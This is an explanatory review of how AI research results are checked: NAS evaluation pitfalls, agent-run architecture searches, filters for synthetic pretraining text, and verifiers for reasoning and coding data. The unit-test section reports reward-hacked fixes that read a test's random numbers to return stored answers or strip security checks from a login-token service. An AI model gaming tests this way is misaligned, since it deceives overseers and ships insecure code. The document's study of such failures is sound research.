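Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended this comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight designs it had found and eight random ones from the same space, using the same training procedure. The searched designs did worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only one method, PDARTS, did better than random on all five datasets.

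Yang and colleagues then kept the designs fixed and changed the training. They trained eight random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with various combinations of well-known tricks, such as hiding part of each image, adding channels to the network and training for longer. The most elaborate procedure beat the simplest by more than 3 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest gain from any search method on that dataset was 0.69. With the best training, one of the random designs reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result.

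A paper that introduces both a new search method and better training can therefore credit the search with gains that came from the training. In the AlphaChip dispute, the result similarly depended on how much effort went into the baseline.

The DARTS search space also left little room for a search to improve on a random design. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from it, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.48. So even one full training run per design is not enough to reliably rank designs this close together.

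Some later papers adopted stricter rules. *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves* (2021) includes a checklist that covers whether the competing methods used the same data, search space and training code, and whether the researchers compared them with random search. The paper's experiments used 30 trials each.

### Searched architectures in released models

EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that Google researchers published in 2019, was an early success. A search produced a small base network, and the researchers made larger versions by increasing its depth, width and image resolution in fixed proportions. The family was more accurate than earlier classifiers of similar size, but the search accounts for only part of the improvement because people devised the scaling rule.

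NVIDIA has used search to make existing language models more efficient. *Puzzle* (2024) starts with a trained model and prepares several more efficient replacements for each block of layers. Each replacement is trained separately to imitate the original block's output. A solver then picks one version of every block to keep quality high within set limits on memory and speed. Two models made this way from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model run 2.17 times as fast and keep 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. They fit on a single H100 chip and needed at most 45 billion tokens of further training, compared with 15 trillion for the original.

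This case is easier to judge than a new architecture because the original model is an obvious baseline, and its blocks provide reference outputs for the replacements to match. NVIDIA researchers took a related approach with Jet-Nemotron in 2025, searching for more efficient attention layers to put into an already trained model.

NVIDIA has also searched for architectures for small language models that are trained from scratch. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that one design found by search was at least 1.21% more accurate on common-sense questions than every baseline with 500 million parameters. The leading laboratories publish little about the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much search contributed to them.

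### ASI-Arch and its critics

Older search programs choose from a space of designs that people defined. Language models can write the code for a new layer, so they can search a much larger space. In 2025 a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University introduced ASI-Arch in a paper originally titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a revised account.

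The system searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, which takes less computation but can lose details. One AI agent proposes a design and writes the code, another trains it, and a third analyses the result for the next round. A third of each design's score comes from a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

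ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them passed its filters by beating DeltaNet, an existing linear attention design. The researchers tried about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and called 105 of them state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it doesn't independently confirm the results.

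Critics of the first version thought its claims were inflated and suspected that many winning designs had been lucky in noisy tests. They also worried that the AI judge might score a design higher because its description was persuasive. The results at 1.3 billion parameters partly support the suspicion about luck. The table shows average accuracy relative to DeltaNet, in percentage points.

| Model | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
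|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (human design) | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 (human design) | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| ASI-Arch, average of five | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| ASI-Arch, best of five | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best model's gain is nearly three times Mamba2's. But that model is the best of five, and most of its gain is on benchmarks that guided the search. Its smaller gain on new benchmarks doesn't prove that the search overfitted, because Mamba2, which nobody had selected using the old benchmarks, also lost its lead on the new ones.

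The averages are also sensitive to single tests. Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, has a lower average than DeltaNet mostly because it scored 6.6 points lower on one set of yes-or-no questions. That result lowers its average by about half a point, which is more than Mamba2's lead. The paper's table gives one score per model and no range from repeated training, so it's hard to say which of these differences would remain if the models were trained again.

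Speed is another problem for the comparison. The five designs were each trained on 15 billion tokens, regardless of how long that took. They train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and use 42% to 99% more memory. In the same time on the same hardware, DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text.

Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search program, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch's best designs were better. But 37.4% of its attempts produced a usable design, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, so it had about 45 designs to choose from instead of 10. The comparison shows that ASI-Arch is good at producing designs that work, but is weaker evidence that it learns which ones are promising.

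### Agent-run searches in 2026

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRA-Compose, one of two kinds of task that researchers at Meta gave to agents. In it, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange standard parts, such as attention layers and Mamba layers, into new networks. The agents tested models with millions of parameters, and the researchers trained enlarged versions of the best designs. At 1 billion parameters, two of the 14 resulting architectures were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than the Llama 3.2 architecture. They also did better than designs from Composer, an earlier Meta search method (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026, *Composer*). Composer is a useful baseline because it compares the agents' designs with those of another search method, not only with a human design.

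In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms. Their best designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two long-text tests. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, a catalogue entry, notes that people defined the design space and the evaluation, and that Meta had released neither code nor weights when the paper appeared. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the comparisons.

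In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) dealt with the speed problem by giving every architecture the same amount of computation, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on less text. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each prompted with a different scientific background, tested 63 designs of 150 million parameters each. The winner, CFDN, changes how the existing GDN2 design stores information.

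CFDN's largest gain was in retrieval, finding a fact placed earlier in a long text. On the quick test that guided the search, CFDN scored 50.0%, compared with 28.9% for GDN2. On the full test, the scores were 29.8% and 25.8%, so the gain on the quick test was about five times as large. At 1.3 billion parameters, the retrieval lead shrank to 0.4 points, but CFDN had the best average in every category. On common-sense questions, it scored 54.5%, compared with 53.9% for the best of the three baselines.

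The choice of target also changed what the agents found. When Liu and colleagues had them optimise only for text prediction, the winning design was much better than CFDN on one of the two prediction tests but worse on the other, and also worse on common-sense questions and retrieval.

Random sampling is harder to define when agents write code, because random code would hardly ever run. A similar baseline would ask the same language model for many designs without showing it any results, and train those designs with the same budget. Liu and colleagues came closest to this when they removed each agent's private memory, which cut the best overall score from 1.04 to 0.56, but those agents could still see the team's shared results.

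### What researchers can check before training

A program can check a few properties of an architecture before it is trained. It can run one batch through the untrained network to confirm that the matrix shapes fit, and count the parameters exactly. For example, a layer that connects 1,024 inputs to 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights, excluding biases. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) gives its agents a parameter budget and the required inputs and outputs as hard constraints. Liu and colleagues also time each design and reject any whose training step takes at least 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.

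A language model must also not have access to future tokens, because it could then copy the next word instead of predicting it. Suppose a layer subtracts the average value of all tokens in the text from each token's value. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the first token becomes −1. If the last value changes to 9, the average is 4 and the first token becomes −3. The layer therefore leaks information from later tokens to earlier ones.

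Xu and colleagues tested for this by changing later tokens and checking whether the network's internal values for earlier tokens stayed the same. The test covers only the inputs tried, and they applied it only to the designs that reached 340 million parameters.

A mediocre architecture can pass all these checks, so outcome evaluation is needed to test whether it learns well. The early stages of a search, which use little compute, can misjudge even whether a design has a leak. For its 20-million-parameter models, ASI-Arch relied on automatic code review and a rule that discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that a leak explained the low loss. The rule would also have discarded a real improvement of that size.

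## Quality control of synthetic text for pretraining

Training text, like an architecture, can't be checked against a right answer, so the best test of it is to train a model on it. But text allows more checks than an architecture does, because people and programs can read it before training starts. Developers now run trillions of tokens of generated text through such checks, most of which don't test whether the text is true.

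### Rewriting documents and writing new ones

Meta pretrained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens, and good web pages are too scarce to supply that many without repetition. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which the benefit of repeating text shrank after about four passes. Generated text is one way to get more tokens without repeating pages.

DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) distinguishes source rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document, from the generator-driven method, in which it writes a new one from a prompt. The table shows an invented source paragraph and two rewrites.

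| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | The Eldmoor footbridge opened in 1931. It is 84 metres long. A flood damaged it in 1968, and the town reopened it two years later with a steel deck in place of the wooden one. |
| Good rewrite | Question: When could people use the Eldmoor footbridge again after the flood? Answer: In 1970, once the town had fitted a steel deck. |
| Faulty rewrite | The 84-metre Eldmoor footbridge, which dates from 1931, reopened in 1968 after a flood. It now has a steel deck. |

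A prompt for new text might be "Explain to a school pupil how engineers repair an old bridge." The model relies on what it learned in its own training, and there is no source text to compare the result with.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, paired related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trained a model to write the second from the first. They then had the model write new documents based on ones picked at random from the whole collection. On question-answering tests, a 6-billion-parameter model trained partly on this text scored 1.3 points higher than a baseline trained only on the original documents, repeated. A model trained on far more real text scored 2.3 points higher than that baseline, so the generated text gave a bit more than half that gain.

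### From the Phi models to trillions of tokens

Microsoft's Phi models were the first well-known attempt to pretrain on synthetic text written from scratch. Tramel (2026), an NVIDIA researcher, traces their growth in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*. Phi-1, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material. It solved 50.6% of the problems in a standard coding test, about as many as models ten times its size. Phi-4, from 2024, used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, which made up 40% of its training text. Tramel argues that the method can't reach trillions of tokens because nobody can list everything a model ought to know. Rewriting existing web text avoids this problem because the web already covers the topics.

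NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It also turned high-quality pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC scored 59.0 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 53.4 for the model trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered web dataset. But that part of Nemotron-CC also came from a different selection of web pages, so the rewriting accounts for only some of the gain.

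DatologyAI reports larger gains for its own method, BeyondWeb. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb text averaged 63.7% over 14 tests, compared with 61.1% for one trained on Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. The BeyondWeb model matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion, a 7.7-fold reduction. This figure leaves out the computation used to generate the text. Including Tramel's estimates of it lowers the saving in computation to between 5.8 and 6.9 times. However, RedPajama is a weak baseline, and BeyondWeb started from a selected part of DCLM. DatologyAI also sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

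Rewritten text is widely used. DatologyAI says the developers of models including Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported substantial use of it or clear gains from it.

### How much generated text helps

The benefit of synthetic text depends heavily on its proportion in the training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text. But with a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text, models with large data budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. The comparison was with unfiltered web text, so the gain is likely to be smaller for developers who already filter carefully.

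Models trained only on textbook-style text written from scratch had a clearly higher loss than those trained on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds stayed behind. Kang and colleagues also found that generated text seemed less useful as models grew, so tests on small models alone may overstate its value.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, varied the prompt, the rewriting model and the source. In their main experiments, they trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten. The table gives average scores over 12 tests. The scores are low because the models are small.

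| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web pages | 8.83 |
| High-quality web pages | 11.82 |
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| High-quality pages, half rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as lists of common questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most of the older prompts add little beyond good web text. That is true when the baseline is DCLM, but 11 of the 12 prompts improved on the pages that the model was rewriting. The mathematics format beat DCLM by a total of 16.2 points over the 12 tests, and 11.3 of those points came from SQuAD, a reading test in which a model answers questions about a passage. The format did worse than DCLM on tests of everyday common sense.

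Rewritten low-quality pages were still useful. Replacing half of the high-quality pages with them raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99. Using a larger rewriting model didn't help much, and for the mathematics format, a model with 1 billion parameters gave better results than one with 27 billion.

The most surprising result is that models trained on the less accurate rewrites scored higher. Those trained on rewrites by SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, averaged 16.55 over the four new formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Only 57.3% of the equations in SmolLM2's mathematics problems were correct, and 23% of its outputs contained no digits. Qwen 3 got 78.9% of its equations right and nearly always followed the instructions.

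Niklaus and colleagues think variety explains this, because 76% of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same ten characters. Their figures only weakly support that explanation. Among 10,000 outputs, Falcon 3 produced 476 different openings and Gemma 3 produced 1,857, but Falcon 3's text trained better models. Another possible explanation is that SmolLM2's developers had trained it specifically to rewrite text. Whatever the reason, text full of wrong sums can improve test scores, so a high score is weak evidence that the text is accurate.

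### Microsoft's decision to avoid generated text

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model released in June 2026. Its developers used no model-generated text in its 30 trillion pretraining tokens and tried to remove AI-written pages from the material they collected. They also rejected distillation from other companies' models (training on those models' outputs).

The team's principle is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The team accepts that a model gains abilities faster by imitation, but argues that a model built this way is harder to steer and less robust during long reinforcement learning. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics contest and is competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on many tests. These results are strong evidence that a developer can train a competitive model without generated text. They don't show that generated text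 would have made the model worse. Testing that would require training two versions that differ only in whether they used generated text.

The policy left Microsoft with only about 0.3 trillion tokens of good mathematics text, which it repeated more than five times on average during training. AI still influenced the training text. Language models rated the quality of some pages, and a Qwen model helped to find documents with similar meanings. When a language model extracted text from a web page, it could keep or delete passages but not add any.

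### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated documents, which waste computation and encourage a model to memorise text. Exact copies are easy to find because a program can reduce each document to a short code and compare the codes. To find near-copies, a program lists the short runs of words in each document and estimates

similarity = runs in both documents ÷ runs in either document

If two documents have 200 runs each and share 180, their similarity is 180 ÷ 220, or about 0.82. Microsoft's threshold is 0.8, so its pipeline would treat them as duplicates.

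The method works well on copied web pages but misses most rewrites, because their wording is new. For example, the good rewrite of the Eldmoor paragraph shares almost no runs with its source. If a page contains a false claim and a model rewrites it five ways, all five versions can stay in the dataset. A program that compares meanings would find them, but it would also delete the rewrites the developer paid to make.

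Microsoft also looks for pages built from the same template by reducing each page to its most frequent tokens and comparing the results. A similar check might catch some of the repetition in Qwen 3's mathematics problems. No form of deduplication verifies that the remaining copy is true.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents. Developers usually have a large language model grade a sample of pages, then train the small model to predict those grades, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. For Nemotron-CC, two large models graded about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.

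Such classifiers are good at removing spam, garbled text and advertising, but they can also discard a lot of useful text. Su and colleagues estimate that each of two popular classifiers identifies only about 10% of the high-quality tokens. They combined three classifiers and gave each document the highest of the three scores. This keeps more good text, but a page that any one classifier overrates also gets a high score.

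The team then divided the documents into 20 groups by score and tested each group by continuing to train a partly trained model on a mixture that drew 34% of its text from that group. It used the results to decide which groups to label as high quality. This test was sensible because a classifier's score is only a proxy for quality, but it measures each group as a whole, so it can't identify bad documents within one.

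A classifier can also learn from generated text. In *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents as examples of good writing in languages with little high-quality text, and the resulting filter matched rules written by human experts. However, a filter trained this way could favour fluent machine-written pages, including false ones. The faulty rewrite about the footbridge, for example, is short and clear, and nothing in its style reveals the wrong date.

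### Removing test questions

If the training text contains questions from a test, the model can memorise the answers, and its score will overstate its ability. Developers look for long runs of words that appear in both the training text and the test. Niklaus and colleagues flagged any document that shared ten words in a row with a test. Microsoft looks for approximate matches to runs of 20 words and excludes all of Hugging Face's website, where many researchers post tests.

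These methods catch copied questions. Microsoft AI calls its own methods imperfect. It describes how text chosen to improve coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge, a sign of what the methods miss. The team therefore relies on private tests that it is confident are not on the web.

Rewriting can make leaked test questions harder to detect. A search for matching words will find a web page that copies a test question and its answer, but it may miss a rewrite that asks the same thing differently. Niklaus and colleagues report 735 flagged documents per billion tokens in their rewritten text, compared with 841 in its source, as evidence that rewriting doesn't increase leakage. The drop could also mean that rewriting hid some leaked questions from the search. DCLM, the baseline that the rewritten text beat, had only 365 flagged documents per billion tokens. But at most 0.057% of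 documents were flagged, so copied questions alone probably don't explain the gains.

### Comparing a rewrite with its source

A factual comparison tests whether a rewrite makes the same claims as its source. The simplest version checks that every number in the rewrite also appears in the source. This would catch a rewrite that described an 84-metre bridge as 94 metres.

It would fail on both Eldmoor rewrites. The good one contains 1970, which the source only implies with "two years later". The faulty one uses only numbers from the source but attaches 1968 to the wrong event. A language model could compare the meanings instead, but it can make mistakes too.

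Su and colleagues instructed their model to preserve facts and concrete details. The post-processing steps they list remove unfinished answers, stray formatting, stock opening phrases and very short outputs, but none compares the facts with the source. They found that the model dropped details when given long passages, so they split documents into shorter pieces.

Microsoft's rule for extracting text is much easier to check. If a model can only delete text, a program can rule out invented sentences by confirming that everything left appears in the original in the same order. Deletion can still change the meaning, for example by removing "not" or a sentence that corrects an earlier one.

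Comparing synthetic text with its source, even perfectly, doesn't reveal false claims copied from the source. Developers also can't use this method on text written from scratch unless they find outside sources for each claim. Worked answers to mathematics problems are an exception, because a program can often check the result.

### What reading 3,000 documents can establish

People notice faults that nobody thought to write a check for. Niklaus and colleagues published some of their outputs, and a reader can find several faults in a few minutes. One prompt asked for a mathematics problem, but the model wrote "Who was Paul Revere Williams", followed by a short biography labelled "Solution". Another document defines cardiac output partly as "cardiac output".

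People can read only a tiny part of a large dataset. Suppose they read 3,000 documents chosen at random and find no faults. If 1 in 1,000 documents in the dataset were faulty, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The readers can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but a dataset of a billion documents could still contain up to about a million faulty ones.

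If a sample of N documents contains no bad ones, the upper limit on the share of bad documents in the full set is about 3/N. To bring that limit down to 1,000 bad documents in a billion, people would have to read three million and find nothing wrong. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every fault. If they miss half, the limit doubles to two million. Most readers would miss the wrong date in the footbridge rewrite unless they had the source next to it.

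Rare faults can be concentrated in one subject. If 10,000 documents in a corpus of a billion give the same wrong dose for a medicine, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one of them. A developer can sample medical documents separately, but has to know to check that subject.

### Small-scale trials

After these checks, developers train small models on each candidate dataset and pick the dataset that gives the best results. This directly tests the text's effect on a model, and can reveal that a model learns very little from a clean-looking dataset. It can't identify individual bad documents, and the best dataset for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

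Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often such trials identify the better dataset. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, the one that worked better at 150 million parameters also worked better at 1 billion, which corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.6.

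The reliability of these predictions depended on the test. Tiny models could predict the large models' results on an easy science test with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were almost unpredictable until the large models were partly trained. Measuring the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer often worked better than counting correct answers, because the probability can rise before the model starts getting questions right.

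The training settings can also reverse the result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM produced the better model at one reasonable learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) but the worse model at another that was slightly higher.

A simplified version of their explanation considers a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in loss is roughly

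−aη + ½bη²

Here a measures how well the training text matches what the developer wants the model to learn, and b measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has a = 3 and b = 20, while dataset B has a = 2 and b = 4. At a step size of η = 0.05, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.125 versus 0.095), but at η = 0.2, B lowers it more (0.32 versus 0.2).

The second term hardly matters when the learning rate η is very small, so Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate, even though this makes the models worse. Across 23 datasets, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model trained at this rate had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings the researchers had tuned for each dataset. This is a large improvement for a simple change, but they haven't shown that it works for models hundreds of times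 larger.

Researchers disagree about whether to compare datasets by training models of several sizes or just one. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The best dataset changed with the size of the model and the amount of text, so they recommend fitting a curve to results from several sizes and extending it to larger models. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, and none beat using a single small size with the same amount of computation. The results may conflict because Magnusson and colleagues predicted test scores with a fixed ratio of text to parameters, while Ardalani and colleagues predicted loss and varied the ratio.

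Niklaus and colleagues found that the benefit of rewritten text held as models grew. Adding tables raised the average score by 4.7 points at 500 million parameters and 5.2 at 6.2 billion, far more than the variation between repeated runs. But every model in that comparison was trained on only 21 billion tokens, while MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on about 1,400 times as many.

For an earlier model, Microsoft AI compared a data mixture rich in science and mathematics with one that was about half code. The first did better on science text in small trials, as expected. When the team trained models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens, the first mixture led initially, but the code-heavy one overtook it midway through training. The team suspects two science sources that made up 11.8% of the first mixture and only 0.3% of the second. Their text was high-quality but repetitive,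 which may have helped small models more than large ones. Microsoft AI then began comparing how mixtures improved across several model sizes. For MAI-Thinking-1, the same mixture won when the team repeated the trial with 2.8 times as much computation.

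## Checking machine-written reasoning data

Mathematics problems usually have answer keys, and programming tasks can come with tests. Developers can therefore build training data from a model's own work. They have the model solve many problems, run a verifier on the solutions and keep those that pass. The quality of the data depends on the verifier's mistakes, what it doesn't check and how difficult the problems are.

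### How worked solutions become training data

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic loop. The researchers started with a model with 6 billion parameters, thousands of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to write the next batch. On a test of everyday common sense, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

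In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it can't solve. For those, the researchers gave the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This adds harder questions to the data but weakens the check, because a model that has been given the answer can reach it through almost any reasoning, sound or not.

Rejection sampling means generating many solutions and keeping the accepted ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a leading model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples, then reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling with more fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The rejection-sampling stage used about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek also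 trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on these samples, so the same filtered dataset became a component of several later models.

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier directly. In DeepSeek's method, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. Training then compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

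If one attempt in eight passes, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing attempt has an advantage of about 2.6, so training makes it much more likely. If six of the eight pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of only about 0.6. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Reinforcement learning can also succeed without worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Microsoft AI likewise started reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 without first exposing the model to written reasoning.

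### Why hard problems give worse data

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. The table shows what it accepts from 10,000 attempts at problems of different difficulty.

| Right attempts | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Wrong share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 500 (5%) | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 200 (2%) | 190 | 490 | 72% |

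The verifier is equally accurate in every row. The data gets worse because hard problems produce so many wrong attempts that the 5% the verifier accepts outnumber the right ones.

Rejecting right solutions does less damage than accepting wrong ones. In the last row, a verifier that accepts half of the right solutions and 0.1% of the wrong ones would keep 100 right and about 10 wrong, so 9% of the data would be wrong. The developer could generate more solutions to replace the right ones it rejected.

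Even data that is 72% wrong can improve a model whose attempts were 98% wrong. If the model learned to reproduce this mixture exactly, 28% of its next attempts would be right, and filtering them with the same verifier would leave a dataset that was only 12% wrong. This assumes the verifier's mistakes are random. If it always accepts one kind of wrong solution, that kind also becomes more common with each round.

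### What each verifier establishes

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer matches the key | Rejecting a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the inputs tried | Accepting a program that fails on other inputs |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Accepting a proof of a statement that doesn't match the problem |
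| Model judge | A language model rated the answer as right | Accepting an empty or misleading answer |

These are only tendencies. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

### Answer matching

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common answer checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of right answers. On a set of science questions, that figure fell below 60%. A checker may, for example, reject "180 minutes" because the answer key gives "3 hours".

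*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 solutions that one checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. (This doesn't mean that the checker rejected 38.5% of all right answers.) Early in reinforcement learning, the checker found no right attempt for half of the problems, although this was true of only 35%, so the model learned nothing from some problems it had solved.

Small differences in a checker's settings can greatly affect its results. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 known answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, including one program under two different settings. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Under both settings of that program, most failures came from spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Real models don't write all these variants equally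 often, so the rates don't measure how many errors occur in training.

One of Xin's checkers also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. It accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, and it accepted every off-by-one answer tested from that size up. The kernel test that passed a softmax of all zeros had the opposite problem, an absolute tolerance too loose for small numbers.

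Developers can recover some wrongly rejected answers by sending only the rejections to a second, model-based verifier. When Huang and colleagues did this, the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took about a quarter longer.

### Unit tests

A typical task for a coding agent pairs a bug report from an open-source project with the tests that came with the project's own fix. The agent sees the report but not the tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of such tasks, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). They used two AI models to look for faulty tests and wrong fixes, and counted an error only if running code reproduced it.

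Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. One test, for example, relied on an internal function that the bug report never mentioned. In a selection of tasks that had passed the audit, 26.1% of the distinct fixes that passed the tests were wrong, and another 37.3% were unclear.

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of the never-solved ones had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. On one task, adding a sentence to the bug report raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

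Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two coding benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Dropping only the tasks that were never solved gave no such gain. Those tasks do little harm because they almost never produce a reward. Faulty tasks that a model sometimes solves do more harm, because training then favours fixes that happen to match a detail missing from the report.

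Stricter tests mattered less. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes, but the trained model's scores didn't detectably change. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which a model trained with stricter tests finished 0.20 points ahead of one trained with weak tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Wrong fixes also end up in published training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined solutions from the SWE-smith project that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train a coding model. Of 873 that differed from the reference fix, a model-based review judged 6.9% to be wrong. Other reviews would put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. The rate was 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another public training set, and 2.3% for a sample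 of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. These rates aren't directly comparable with SWE-Gym's because the tasks and the definitions of a wrong fix differ.

One of the wrong SWE-smith fixes detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens. A model trained on these fixes learns from them as if they were good engineering.

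### Proof checkers

Lean, the language that researchers have used to prove kernels correct, can also check every step of a solution to a mathematics problem. But a person, or often an AI system, first has to translate the problem into a formal statement.

Suppose the translation mistakenly assumes a real number x with x² = −1. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof that x equals 7 or any other number. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements like this one and statements that cannot be proved.

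One system translates a model's most common answer into Lean and rewards that answer only if a proof succeeds. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, so translation removed much of the certainty Lean provides. The rewards were still useful. In one comparison, a model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, while training with a real answer key gave 35.56.

### Model judges

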